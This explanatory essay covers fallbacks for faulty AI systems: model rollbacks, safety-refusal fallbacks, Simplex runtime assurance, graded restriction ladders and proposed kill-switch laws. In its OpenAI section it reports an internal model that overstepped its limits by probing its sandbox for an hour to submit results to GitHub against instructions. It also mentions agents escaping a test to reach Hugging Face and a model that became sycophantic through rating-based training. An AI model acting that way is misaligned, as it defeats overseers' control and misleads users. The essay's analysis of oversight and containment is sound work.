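| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
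| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended; late that night, changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI restored the old version of ChatGPT in stages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 April that free users had it back and that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

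The main advantage of a swap over a shutdown is that users could keep using ChatGPT during the change. But many of them kept getting the faulty model for another day. OpenAI says it took 24 hours over the swap so that the service would stay stable and no new problems would be introduced. If the retailer moved its claims back to an earlier version at a steady pace over 24 hours, the faulty version would decide half of them on average and lose $36,000. That is more than the $28,800 cost of stopping all refunds for the day, so the retailer would need the fallback while it made the change. OpenAI's quick edit to the instructions served a similar purpose, although the company doesn't report how much it helped.

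Detecting the fault took longer than reversing it, and the tests before the release had failed to catch it. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped cause the fault. It then used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to score well. Testing a replacement on real traffic is useful only if staff measure something that the fault would make worse.

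### Replacing the model for a single request

A swap can also cover a single request. When a safety classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, for example about cybersecurity or biology, another Claude model can answer it. This swap relies on the other model being less capable, so that its answer can do less harm, and leaves Fable 5 itself unchanged.

Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, from the model's launch, named Opus 4.8 as the replacement. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* reports that by late 2026, blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, but blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically and show the user a notice. The conversation stays with the replacement until the user changes back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a blocked request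 pauses the conversation.

Developers who build on Fable 5 have to enable the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how it works:

1. A classifier blocks the request, and Fable 5 returns a refusal.
2. Anthropic's servers run the same request on the replacement model.
3. The developer receives one response, which names the model that answered.
4. For about an hour, later requests in that conversation usually go straight to the replacement.

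If the block comes in the middle of an answer and the developer has asked for streaming output, the replacement continues from the text already written but doesn't receive Fable 5's reasoning. If the developer has asked for the whole answer at once, the replacement starts again from the beginning.

The fallback can fail when many people need it at once. If the replacement model is overloaded or the developer has used up the allowance for it, the user gets the original refusal, so Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect. Only a safety refusal triggers the fallback, so it doesn't help during an outage of Fable 5. Because a refusal counts as a successful response, a monitor that checks only for errors will miss it.

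The classifiers check everything that Fable 5 reads, including files and search results, so a document can cause a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. If the user returns to Fable 5, the blocked request is still part of the conversation and may trigger another switch, so Anthropic suggests editing the message before returning. The retailer would have the same problem if it replaced the misled refund system but left the forged notice in place.

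Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of sessions had a fallback, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic's own figure predates the stricter filter that Fable 5 received in July, and it doesn't measure how many of the blocked requests were harmless or how good the replacement's answers were.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a restriction, hidden from users, that limited how effectively it helped with requests about building advanced language models. Willison recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that after protests the company apologised and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The visible version is much better for anyone who depends on the answers, because a developer who knows that a weaker model has answered can check the result or wait, instead of unknowingly building on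 what may be poor work.

### Different models, same mistakes

Replacing a model with a different one works best if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. They took the questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

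| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong. A retailer that picks the best available replacement may therefore get one with many of the same weaknesses, especially if it stays with the same company.

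These percentages leave out every question that only one model got wrong, so they don't show how often a second model repeats the first one's errors. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. A refund decision has only two outcomes, so two models that are both wrong about a claim always agree, and the retailer needs to know how often that happens.

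A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to the retailer's situation. Twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This probably overstates how many errors the models share. If the person who rated a résumé was too harsh, every model that judged it fairly would appear to make the same error.

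All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and none covered faults that appear suddenly in a working system. The retailer can learn more by testing the replacement on the claims that the old system wrongly approved. If the replacement also approves a third of them, the swap cuts the loss from $3,000 to $1,000 an hour, and the retailer still needs another way to stop the rest. A different language model may be no better on those claims, but a simpler controller with a proven safe range is less likely to share the fault because it works differently.

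## Switching to a simpler controller with a proven safe range

A second language model is an uncertain fallback because nobody can prove what it will do. Engineers who build aircraft and other machines often keep a much simpler controller ready instead, and prove that it is safe within a known range of conditions. A more capable controller normally runs the machine, and software switches to the simple one before it is too late for a safe takeover.

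The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, the *Simplex architecture*, in a 2001 article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It is a form of *runtime assurance*, which means checking a controller's commands while the system is in use and replacing any that could be unsafe. The design has three parts:

- The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. It can be an AI system or a person.
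- The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove what it can do.
- The decision module checks each command from the main controller and switches to the backup when necessary.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within conditions where the 747's control laws can stabilize it.

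This approach suits AI systems because developers update them often. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof covers only the checking and backup software. The proof therefore gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller.

### The recoverable set

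A *state* describes the system at one moment, for example a car's position and speed. A state can break no safety rule and still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. The decision module therefore has to keep the car within the *recoverable set*, the states from which the backup can avoid a collision indefinitely.

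Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this set formally. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows one time step after action a in state s. Let b(s) be the action that the backup would take in state s, and U the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states that contains no state in U and for which

if s is in R, then f(s, b(s)) is in R.

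The decision module lets the main controller's action a go ahead only if f(s, a) is in R. Otherwise the backup acts.

If the system starts in R, it never becomes unsafe, whatever the main controller proposes. At each step, either the proposed action passes the check and leads to a state in R, or the backup acts and, by the definition of R, keeps the system in R. The next step therefore also starts in R, so the same argument applies to every later step.

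Engineers can calculate R in advance, or the decision module can simulate the backup's recovery before accepting each command. Simulation adapts better to changing conditions, but its predictions are less accurate further ahead, and it may take too long. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some designs switch to a stored safe plan if the check doesn't finish in time.

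### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller only brakes, at a = 5 m/s². To stop, it needs

v² / (2a) = 400 / 10 = 40 m.

If switching takes half a second, the car covers another 10 m before it starts braking. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 m past the limit before the next check. The module therefore has to switch when the car is 52 m from the obstacle, assuming the speed stays constant until braking begins. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common technique behind the 2 m margin, which is to shrink the recoverable set according to how far the state can change between checks.

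But a faulty AI driver might accelerate during those 0.6 seconds. Accelerating at 3 m/s² would bring the car to 21.8 m/s and increase the total distance to 60 m. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 m to brake to a stop, so it has to switch 79 m before the obstacle. If it switched at 52 m, it could hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h.

A larger margin causes more false trips. Suppose a healthy AI driver brakes as hard as the backup, but starts braking at a distance that is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 80 m. It would always stop in time on its own, but the decision module still interrupts it whenever it hasn't started braking by the switching distance.

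| Switching distance at 20 m/s | What the margin allows for | Healthy approaches interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 52 m | Switching delay and time between checks | 7% |
| 60 m | The same, plus acceleration before the switch | 33% |
| 79 m | Switching delay and time between checks, on a wet road | 97% |

With a margin chosen for wet roads, the decision module would interrupt a driving system that is working correctly almost every time on dry roads. If the car can estimate its grip, the module can use a margin of 52 m on dry roads and 79 m on wet ones.

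### What can break the guarantee

As the wet road example shows, a correct proof can fail when its model of the car is wrong. The decision module also has to know the car's true state. If the AI driver's camera misses a pedestrian and the module relies on the same camera, neither will brake.

Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the main controller must not corrupt the backup or the switching software, the backup must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the kinds of fault its designers planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how an operating-system fault can crash the decision module or the backup and leave the machine unprotected. Sha's group planned to build the backup into a chip, where such a fault couldn't reach it.

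The main controller also can't always be changed freely. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying these designs makes safety depend on the main controller. The 52 m margin has a similar weakness, because it is safe only if the AI driver never accelerates towards an obstacle, and an updated driver might do so.

Designers can also define safety too narrowly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to deep-learning systems, notes that the backup typically just brings the system to a halt. If the proof counts only a collision with something ahead as unsafe, a car that stops in a motorway lane satisfies it. The robotaxis that blocked roads in Wuhan show why the definition should include where a vehicle stops. An aircraft can't halt, so its backup might fly it in a circle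 known to be clear.

Two backups can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for uncrewed aircraft that responds to the most serious danger first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden area. A combined backup could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### Switching back

In the original Simplex designs, the main controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it. This prevents a faulty controller from regaining control, but a single bad command can leave users with the slower backup for the rest of the journey.

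Returning control to the AI system as soon as the danger has passed can cause *chatter*, rapid alternation between the two controllers. It steers back to the edge of the recoverable set, the backup takes over again, and the cycle repeats. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out moving parts, interrupt onboard equipment and give passengers a rough ride.

Phan and colleagues avoid this by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the AI system than for leaving it in control. They tested this on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 41 cm of an obstacle, but the AI system regains control only when the rover is at least 81 cm away. The gap prevents another takeover for at least the next four checks, or 0.4 seconds. For other systems, they simulated what the AI system would do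 next and returned control only if that wouldn't soon trigger another takeover.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a waiting time so the backup can stabilise the vehicle before the main controller returns. The wait also prolongs reduced service. The retailer's fallback costs $6 a minute, so a ten-minute minimum would add as much as $60 to the cost of each false trip.

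Another form of runtime assurance uses a filter that avoids abrupt switches by changing each command as little as safety allows. As the car neared the obstacle, the filter might first reduce the acceleration and only later apply the brakes. This makes control smoother but is more complex and usually needs more computing power.

### Tests with learned controllers

In the rover experiment, the main controller was a neural network that had learned to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup took over in only 456 of 10,000 runs, or about 5%. These takeovers greatly delayed the rover, because the backup was in control for about 16 seconds on average, longer than the 14 seconds an average run took with the network alone.

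While the backup was in control, the software retrained the network and penalised commands that would have left the recoverable set. The researchers then tested the original and retrained networks without a backup on 1,000 starting positions. The original network made an unrecoverable move in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. The retrained network made an unrecoverable move in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the gain might be smaller with a different layout.

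Phan and colleagues also simulated an automatic insulin pump with a deliberately under-trained controller. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The backup can only turn the insulin off, because the pump has no way to counteract a dose already given. Turning it off early enough prevents dangerously low blood sugar, but a patient without insulin will eventually develop dangerously high blood sugar. The proof covers only low blood sugar, so the pump also needs a rule for when to resume insulin.

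Later work has reduced the computation needed for retraining. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) recommends learning from the backup's actions, which avoids simulating what the neural network would have done.

Researchers have since extended the checks beyond steering and braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the learned and safety components work together to detect what is around a vehicle. This could reduce unnecessary switches to the backup, but the safety component may repeat the learned component's errors unless it checks the information it receives. Simple backups can also leave a car safe but stranded. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this by checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its trip within its remaining budget and without entering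 restricted areas.

### A system that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force uses runtime assurance to protect pilots from their own mistakes. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor repeatedly radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

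Auto GCAS continually predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take and compares it with a map of the terrain. It acts when that path, plus a small buffer, would touch the ground. The system then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted this manoeuvre partly because it matched their training.

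The system has three requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots do so. A false fly-up could therefore do far more harm than interrupting one flight, because the system would be off when it was needed to prevent a later crash.

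To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground at different angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers counted a takeover as nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up without scraping the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Pilots can choose a smaller buffer for low flying, but it gives them less protection.

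Auto GCAS doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it relies on has failed. It therefore fails open, leaving the pilot to fly without its protection. This is sensible because a navigation fault could otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system. Their counts are undated and appear to be several years old, so the total is probably higher now. The counts are strong evidence that a last-moment takeover can work, but they don't cover how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For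 F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin fitting the system to two more aircraft types.

### Decisions without a physical model

The main objection to using Simplex for AI systems in general is that many of their decisions have no physical model and no proven safe action. Engineers can calculate how far a braking car will travel, but not whether a customer is lying about a parcel. If an AI system's diagnosis looks doubtful, doing nothing may let the illness get worse. A change to a program can break something nobody thought to test.

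Some recent designs avoid the problem by using AI only where a trusted calculation already exists. *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations, uses learned agents for the main work, validated solvers or collision-avoidance algorithms as backup, and a rules engine to choose between them.

Elsewhere, designers have to accept a weaker guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate can enforce the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change is sound is probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), which uses an independent evaluator to check language models' advice for industrial plants, also disclaims the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

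Simplex can be used for more than controlling machines. Sha gives the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, while verified software prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items and then checks the order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. Crenshaw (2008) argues that the same approach can combine any two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

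Sorting is an easy case because software can check the whole answer. For a refund, it can check only part of the answer, such as whether the amount exceeds the original price or the customer has already been refunded. The retailer can add a conservative rule to pay only after the warehouse has scanned the returned item. If the scans are accurate, the retailer can prove that it pays only for items that were sent back. It still can't prove that the customer didn't damage the item, and honest customers whose parcels get lost have to wait for another decision.

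A spending limit gives the refund system something close to a recoverable set. Suppose the retailer wants to pay out at most $20,000 in any clock hour, and up to 20 payments of $50 can be in progress at once. The software must then start no new payments once it has paid $19,000. The other $1,000 leaves room for payments already in progress, like the 12 m that the car covers before it brakes. The retailer can prove that payments stay within the limit if the software counts correctly and the AI system can't bypass or change it.

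The limit can't distinguish correct refunds from incorrect ones, however. Suppose correct refunds come to $15,000 in a normal hour. The invented fault adds $3,000, so the total is $18,000 and the limit never takes effect. If the retailer lowered the limit to $16,000, new payments would stop after about 53 minutes, when the fault had already cost almost $2,700. An hour with 7% more correct refunds than usual would also trigger the lower limit, even without the fault. Spending limits are therefore much better at preventing a disaster, such as Knight Capital's runaway trading, than at catching a moderate rise in errors.

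The same reasoning applies to actions other than payments. A hospital could let an AI system request extra tests or move a patient up the queue, but not cancel treatment or send anyone home. A software company could let a coding agent edit a separate copy of a program, but not the live version. These restrictions limit the harm from one wrong decision, although extra tests may still delay other patients if the hospital has too few scanners. The operator also needs to limit the total harm from many small actions, because a thousand wrongly issued $20 store credits cost as much as four wrong $5,000 transfers.

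## Reducing what the system may do in steps

An operator can also tighten restrictions like these in stages as evidence of a fault grows, and loosen them as it fades. This is graded degradation. It requires a list of steps, drawn up in advance, each of which allows the system less than the one before:

A₀ ⊃ A₁ ⊃ … ⊃ Aₙ.

Here A₀ is the set of actions the system may take in normal work, and Aₙ is empty or contains only the actions that keep the system in a safe state. The symbol ⊃ means each set contains the next, so a step down never adds an action. A limit on the number of actions per hour also counts as a restriction.

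With graded degradation, the retailer decides beforehand which claims can wait. An overloaded system also does less than usual, but nobody has chosen what is left undone. If a failing server slows the refund system to 450 claims an hour, the 150 claims that wait could be the most urgent ones.

### A ladder for the refund system

The retailer's ladder has six steps. In the fourth, the AI system recommends a decision and a person makes it. The figures rest on one more invented assumption, that 150 of the 600 claims an hour are for more than $40 and that these include all the $50 claims the faulty system wrongly approves. As before, the three reviewers catch 60% of the bad claims and the fixed rules let none through.

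| Step | What still works | Cost of waiting, per hour | Bad refunds per hour if the fault is real | Chance of a fault that justifies the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal work | All 600 claims | $0 | $3,000 | |
| 2. Slower rate | 450 claims of any size | $300 | $2,250 | 40% |
| 3. Cap of $40 | 450 small claims | $300 | $0 | 10% |
| 4. Recommendations only | 90 claims that reviewers decide | $1,020 | $180 | 36% |
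| 5. Fixed rules | 420 simple claims | $360 | $0 | 12% |
| 6. Full stop | Nothing | $1,200 | $0 | 40% |

Each step restricts the AI system further, but doesn't necessarily cause more disruption than the one before. Slowing the system requires evidence as strong as stopping it completely does, even though it seems milder, because it delays a quarter of the claims and prevents only a quarter of the loss. A rate limit, like a spending limit, is more useful when kept in place permanently to restrict what a runaway system can do.

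The supervisor can justify the cap on much weaker evidence because it targets the claims where the fault is. The cap loses that advantage if fraudsters notice it and claim $39 instead of $50. The system would then pay out $2,340 an hour in bad refunds and the cap would prevent only $660 an hour, so the supervisor would have to be 45% sure of a fault to justify it.

Letting the system only make recommendations costs this retailer as much as a full stop, because the three reviewers can decide only 90 claims an hour. The other 510 wait, and a few bad refunds still get through. It would take 20 reviewers to keep up with incoming claims, and more to keep the queue short. Even then, reviewers who catch 60% of the bad claims would let through 24 an hour, worth $1,200. Recommendations suit work that arrives slowly, such as ten software changes a day.

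The retailer should therefore skip the fourth step and go from the cap to the fixed rules. An operator can also go straight to the last step if the possible damage is large enough.

### Moving down and back up

Each step needs a condition for entering it and another for leaving it. The retailer could use these:

| Step | Move down to it when | Move back up when |
|---|---|---|
| Slower rate | Approvals run 20% above the forecast | Approvals have matched the forecast for two hours |
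| Cap of $40 | The monitor raises an alarm | The system decides 50 test claims correctly, including large ones |
| Recommendations only | Enough reviewers are free to keep up | Reviewers agree with 100 recommendations in a row |
| Fixed rules | Bad refunds below $40 appear | Staff have fixed the cause and the system passes the 50 test claims |
| Full stop | Losses continue under the fixed rules, or nobody can tell where they come from | Every unfinished payment is accounted for and a named manager approves |

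The 16% chance that an alarm is real is enough for the cap as well as for the fixed rules.

The evidence needed to lift a restriction should be stronger than the evidence needed to keep the system running in the first place. One reason is that switching costs money. Let C be the hourly cost of the restriction, L the hourly loss it prevents, p the probability of a fault, and K the cost of switching there and back. Restricting the system for an hour costs C + K, so it is worthwhile only if

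p > (C + K) / L.

If the restriction is already in force, lifting it for an hour and then having to reimpose it costs p × L + K on average. That is cheaper than leaving it in place only if

p < (C − K) / L.

Suppose each switch delays 20 claims, as the instance swap did, so K is $80. Instead of using a single threshold of 12%, the retailer should then switch to the fixed rules when the chance of a fault rises above 14.7% and switch back when it falls below 9.3%. With the single threshold, an estimate that moved between 11% and 13% every ten minutes would cause six switches an hour and cost $240. The rover described earlier had a similar gap between the distances at which its AI system lost and regained control.

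A restriction also makes the fault harder to observe. Under the $40 cap, the refund system pays no $50 claims, so an hour without incident doesn't show that it would now decide them correctly. The retailer has to keep testing the system on copies of the large claims.

### How OpenAI brought back a long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI returned an internal model to use in stages. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it kept trying where earlier models had given up. In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

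After several incidents, OpenAI paused all internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, added the monitor that reviews whole runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. After replaying earlier failures, it restored limited access under monitoring. The first safeguards were deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

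On 20 July, several weeks after the return, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. This is modest evidence, because few people had access and OpenAI itself judged what was serious. The report also doesn't cover the hacking tests in which other OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face that month.

OpenAI could pause the model completely because only its own staff used it. An operator with customers would need a fallback during the pause. But the order in which OpenAI restored the model is worth copying. The company brought it back with less access and stricter safeguards than it expected to need, then loosened the safeguards based on evidence from actual use.

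### Reduced modes in cars, card payments and insulin pumps

Other industries have used planned reductions for years. In automated driving, the last step is the *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a warning first. The car asks the driver to take over and, unless there is a severe failure, waits at least ten seconds before it begins stopping on its own. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s².

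At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 m in those ten seconds and another 35 m while braking. At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 m. The reduced mode therefore depends on the steering, brakes and sensors working for several hundred metres after the problem appears. This step mainly protects the car's own passengers, as the stalled taxis in Wuhan showed.

Card payments have a fallback called *stand-in processing*. When a customer pays, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard asks the customer's bank to approve the purchase. If the bank's system doesn't answer in time, the network can decide on the bank's behalf, within limits the bank set in advance. The network later sends the bank a record of what it approved.

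Suppose a bank allows $100 per purchase and $300 per card per day during an outage. Most customers can still buy groceries, but someone with a $400 hotel bill can't pay it. A thief with a stolen card can take at most $300 a day. The bank chooses how much service to keep and how much loss to accept, and it can change either by moving a limit. The retailer's cap works the same way, but the retailer would also need a daily limit per customer to stop someone from making many small claims.

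In its automatic mode, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump uses a glucose sensor to adjust the insulin dose every five minutes. If the pump lacks reliable readings, it can deliver insulin at a fixed safe rate for up to 90 minutes. If the problem continues, it returns to manual mode, which uses the settings that the patient and doctor have chosen.

In 2020, Messer, Berget and colleagues published *Real World Hybrid Closed-Loop Discontinuation*, a study of 92 young people who had started using the automatic mode. Within six months, 28 of them (30%) had stopped using it. They complained most about calibrating the sensor, the number of alarms, and the time it took to keep the system working. Some of the work users must do is to keep the pump in automatic mode or return it there, so the exits probably contributed, but the study didn't isolate their effect.

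The information available to the pump may have justified each exit, but together the interruptions can lead people to stop using a feature that helps them. The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system feared the same reaction from pilots. An operator should measure the harm each interruption causes, and also count how often a system enters each reduced mode and how many users abandon it afterwards.

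### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A bill before the US Congress includes a graded ladder for the largest AI systems, but it doesn't make the ladder compulsory. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write rules for developers. A draft dated 13 July separates the capabilities that the rules must require from those that the Secretary must only consider:

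| Capability | What the Secretary must do |
|---|---|
| Stop the model from producing output | Require it |
| End users' access | Require it |
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk | Require it |
| Shut the system down | Require it |
| Throttle the system's speed, its users' access or its computing power | Consider requiring it |
| Disable or restrict one of the system's capabilities | Consider requiring it |
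| Move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version | Consider requiring it |

The Secretary must also consider the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary could consider all of this and still require only the first four capabilities. A developer could then comply with the rules while leaving a hospital that relies on its model with nothing to switch to.

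Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the press release announcing the bill, describes throttling as a capability developers would be required to have, but the draft bill doesn't support that. The bill's list of required measures does include one narrow measure, suspending particular accounts or users, so the required minimum is more than an all-or-nothing switch.

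The optional framework would also apply earlier than the bill's emergency powers. It covers cases with evidence of a credible risk, whereas the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, and a system hiding its actions from a monitor.

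Under the cost-loss rule, weaker evidence warrants milder measures. If the Secretary left out the framework, developers might have no mild measures available while the evidence was still weak. An emergency order has to be proportionate and could probably require a developer to slow its system down, but a developer that had never built a throttle might be unable to comply.

An order would take effect immediately. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records and, as far as practicable, tell users how the order might affect them. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't decide within five days. The developer could also go to court. The draft provides steps for restricting a system but sets no conditions for lifting an order once the danger has passed.

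The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing. But the draft defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped.

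On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted it passed before Congress ended on 3 January. If it wasn't, its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on which AI proposals could go into a final law. Lieu was due to join the House Democratic leadership in January, which would help him bring the idea back.

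### California's earlier shutdown clause

California came close to enacting a shutdown requirement two years earlier. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers of large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself, and every modified version under the developer's control. The definition excluded copies that other people controlled.

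The clause in California's SB 1047 contained no milder steps and no duty to provide a fallback, but it required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Under the federal bill, the Secretary would consider that risk when writing the rules. California's version was better because the harm depends on who is using the model at the time of the shutdown. SB 1047 also required developers to describe in detail, before training began, the conditions under which they would shut a model down. Neither bill requires them to describe the conditions for restarting it.

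Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the shutdown clause.

The federal bill also uses a $100 million threshold, so it is open to much the same criticism, although the Secretary would have to consider systems' capabilities when updating the definitions each year. The effects of a shutdown also depend on how a model is used. The same model may write advertisements for one customer and sort emergency calls for another, and a rule based on training cost doesn't account for which of them could tolerate an outage.

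### Not knowing which mode is on

Each step adds a mode, and people can lose track of which mode the system is in. In July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco believed that the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power, was maintaining their speed. The pilot's earlier actions had put it into a mode that no longer controlled speed. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had misunderstood how the automation worked.

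Engineers call this *mode confusion*. In the refund case, a shop assistant who doesn't know about the $40 cap may promise a customer an immediate $50 refund. The AI system may also tell a customer that the money is on its way if its instructions still allow $50 payments but the payment software blocks them.

The retailer should therefore enforce each restriction in the payment software and also update the AI system's instructions. Staff need one display that shows the current step, when it began and what the system can't do. The retailer should also tell customers about the change, at least when it affects them. Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 was a problem because it was hidden from customers.

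Fewer steps also mean less confusion. The refund ladder would be better with four steps than with six, because two of the six require as much or nearly as much evidence as a full stop and add little benefit.

### Fallbacks that fail when people need them

A reduced mode that nobody uses can stop working without anyone noticing. The retailer may add a new kind of gift card that the old fixed rules can't process, or change a database that those rules read. In a survey reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks ran the survey and sells security software, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact figure. The survey covered only shutdown, and organisations probably test reduced modes even less.

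A ten-minute drill each month, running on the fixed rules, would cost the retailer $60, or $720 a year. With one fault in every 1,000 hours, the retailer can expect almost nine faults a year. If the rules failed during one of them, it would have to stop the system instead, which costs an extra $840 an hour. With one-hour faults, the drills are worth their cost if an untested fallback would fail more than about one time in ten.

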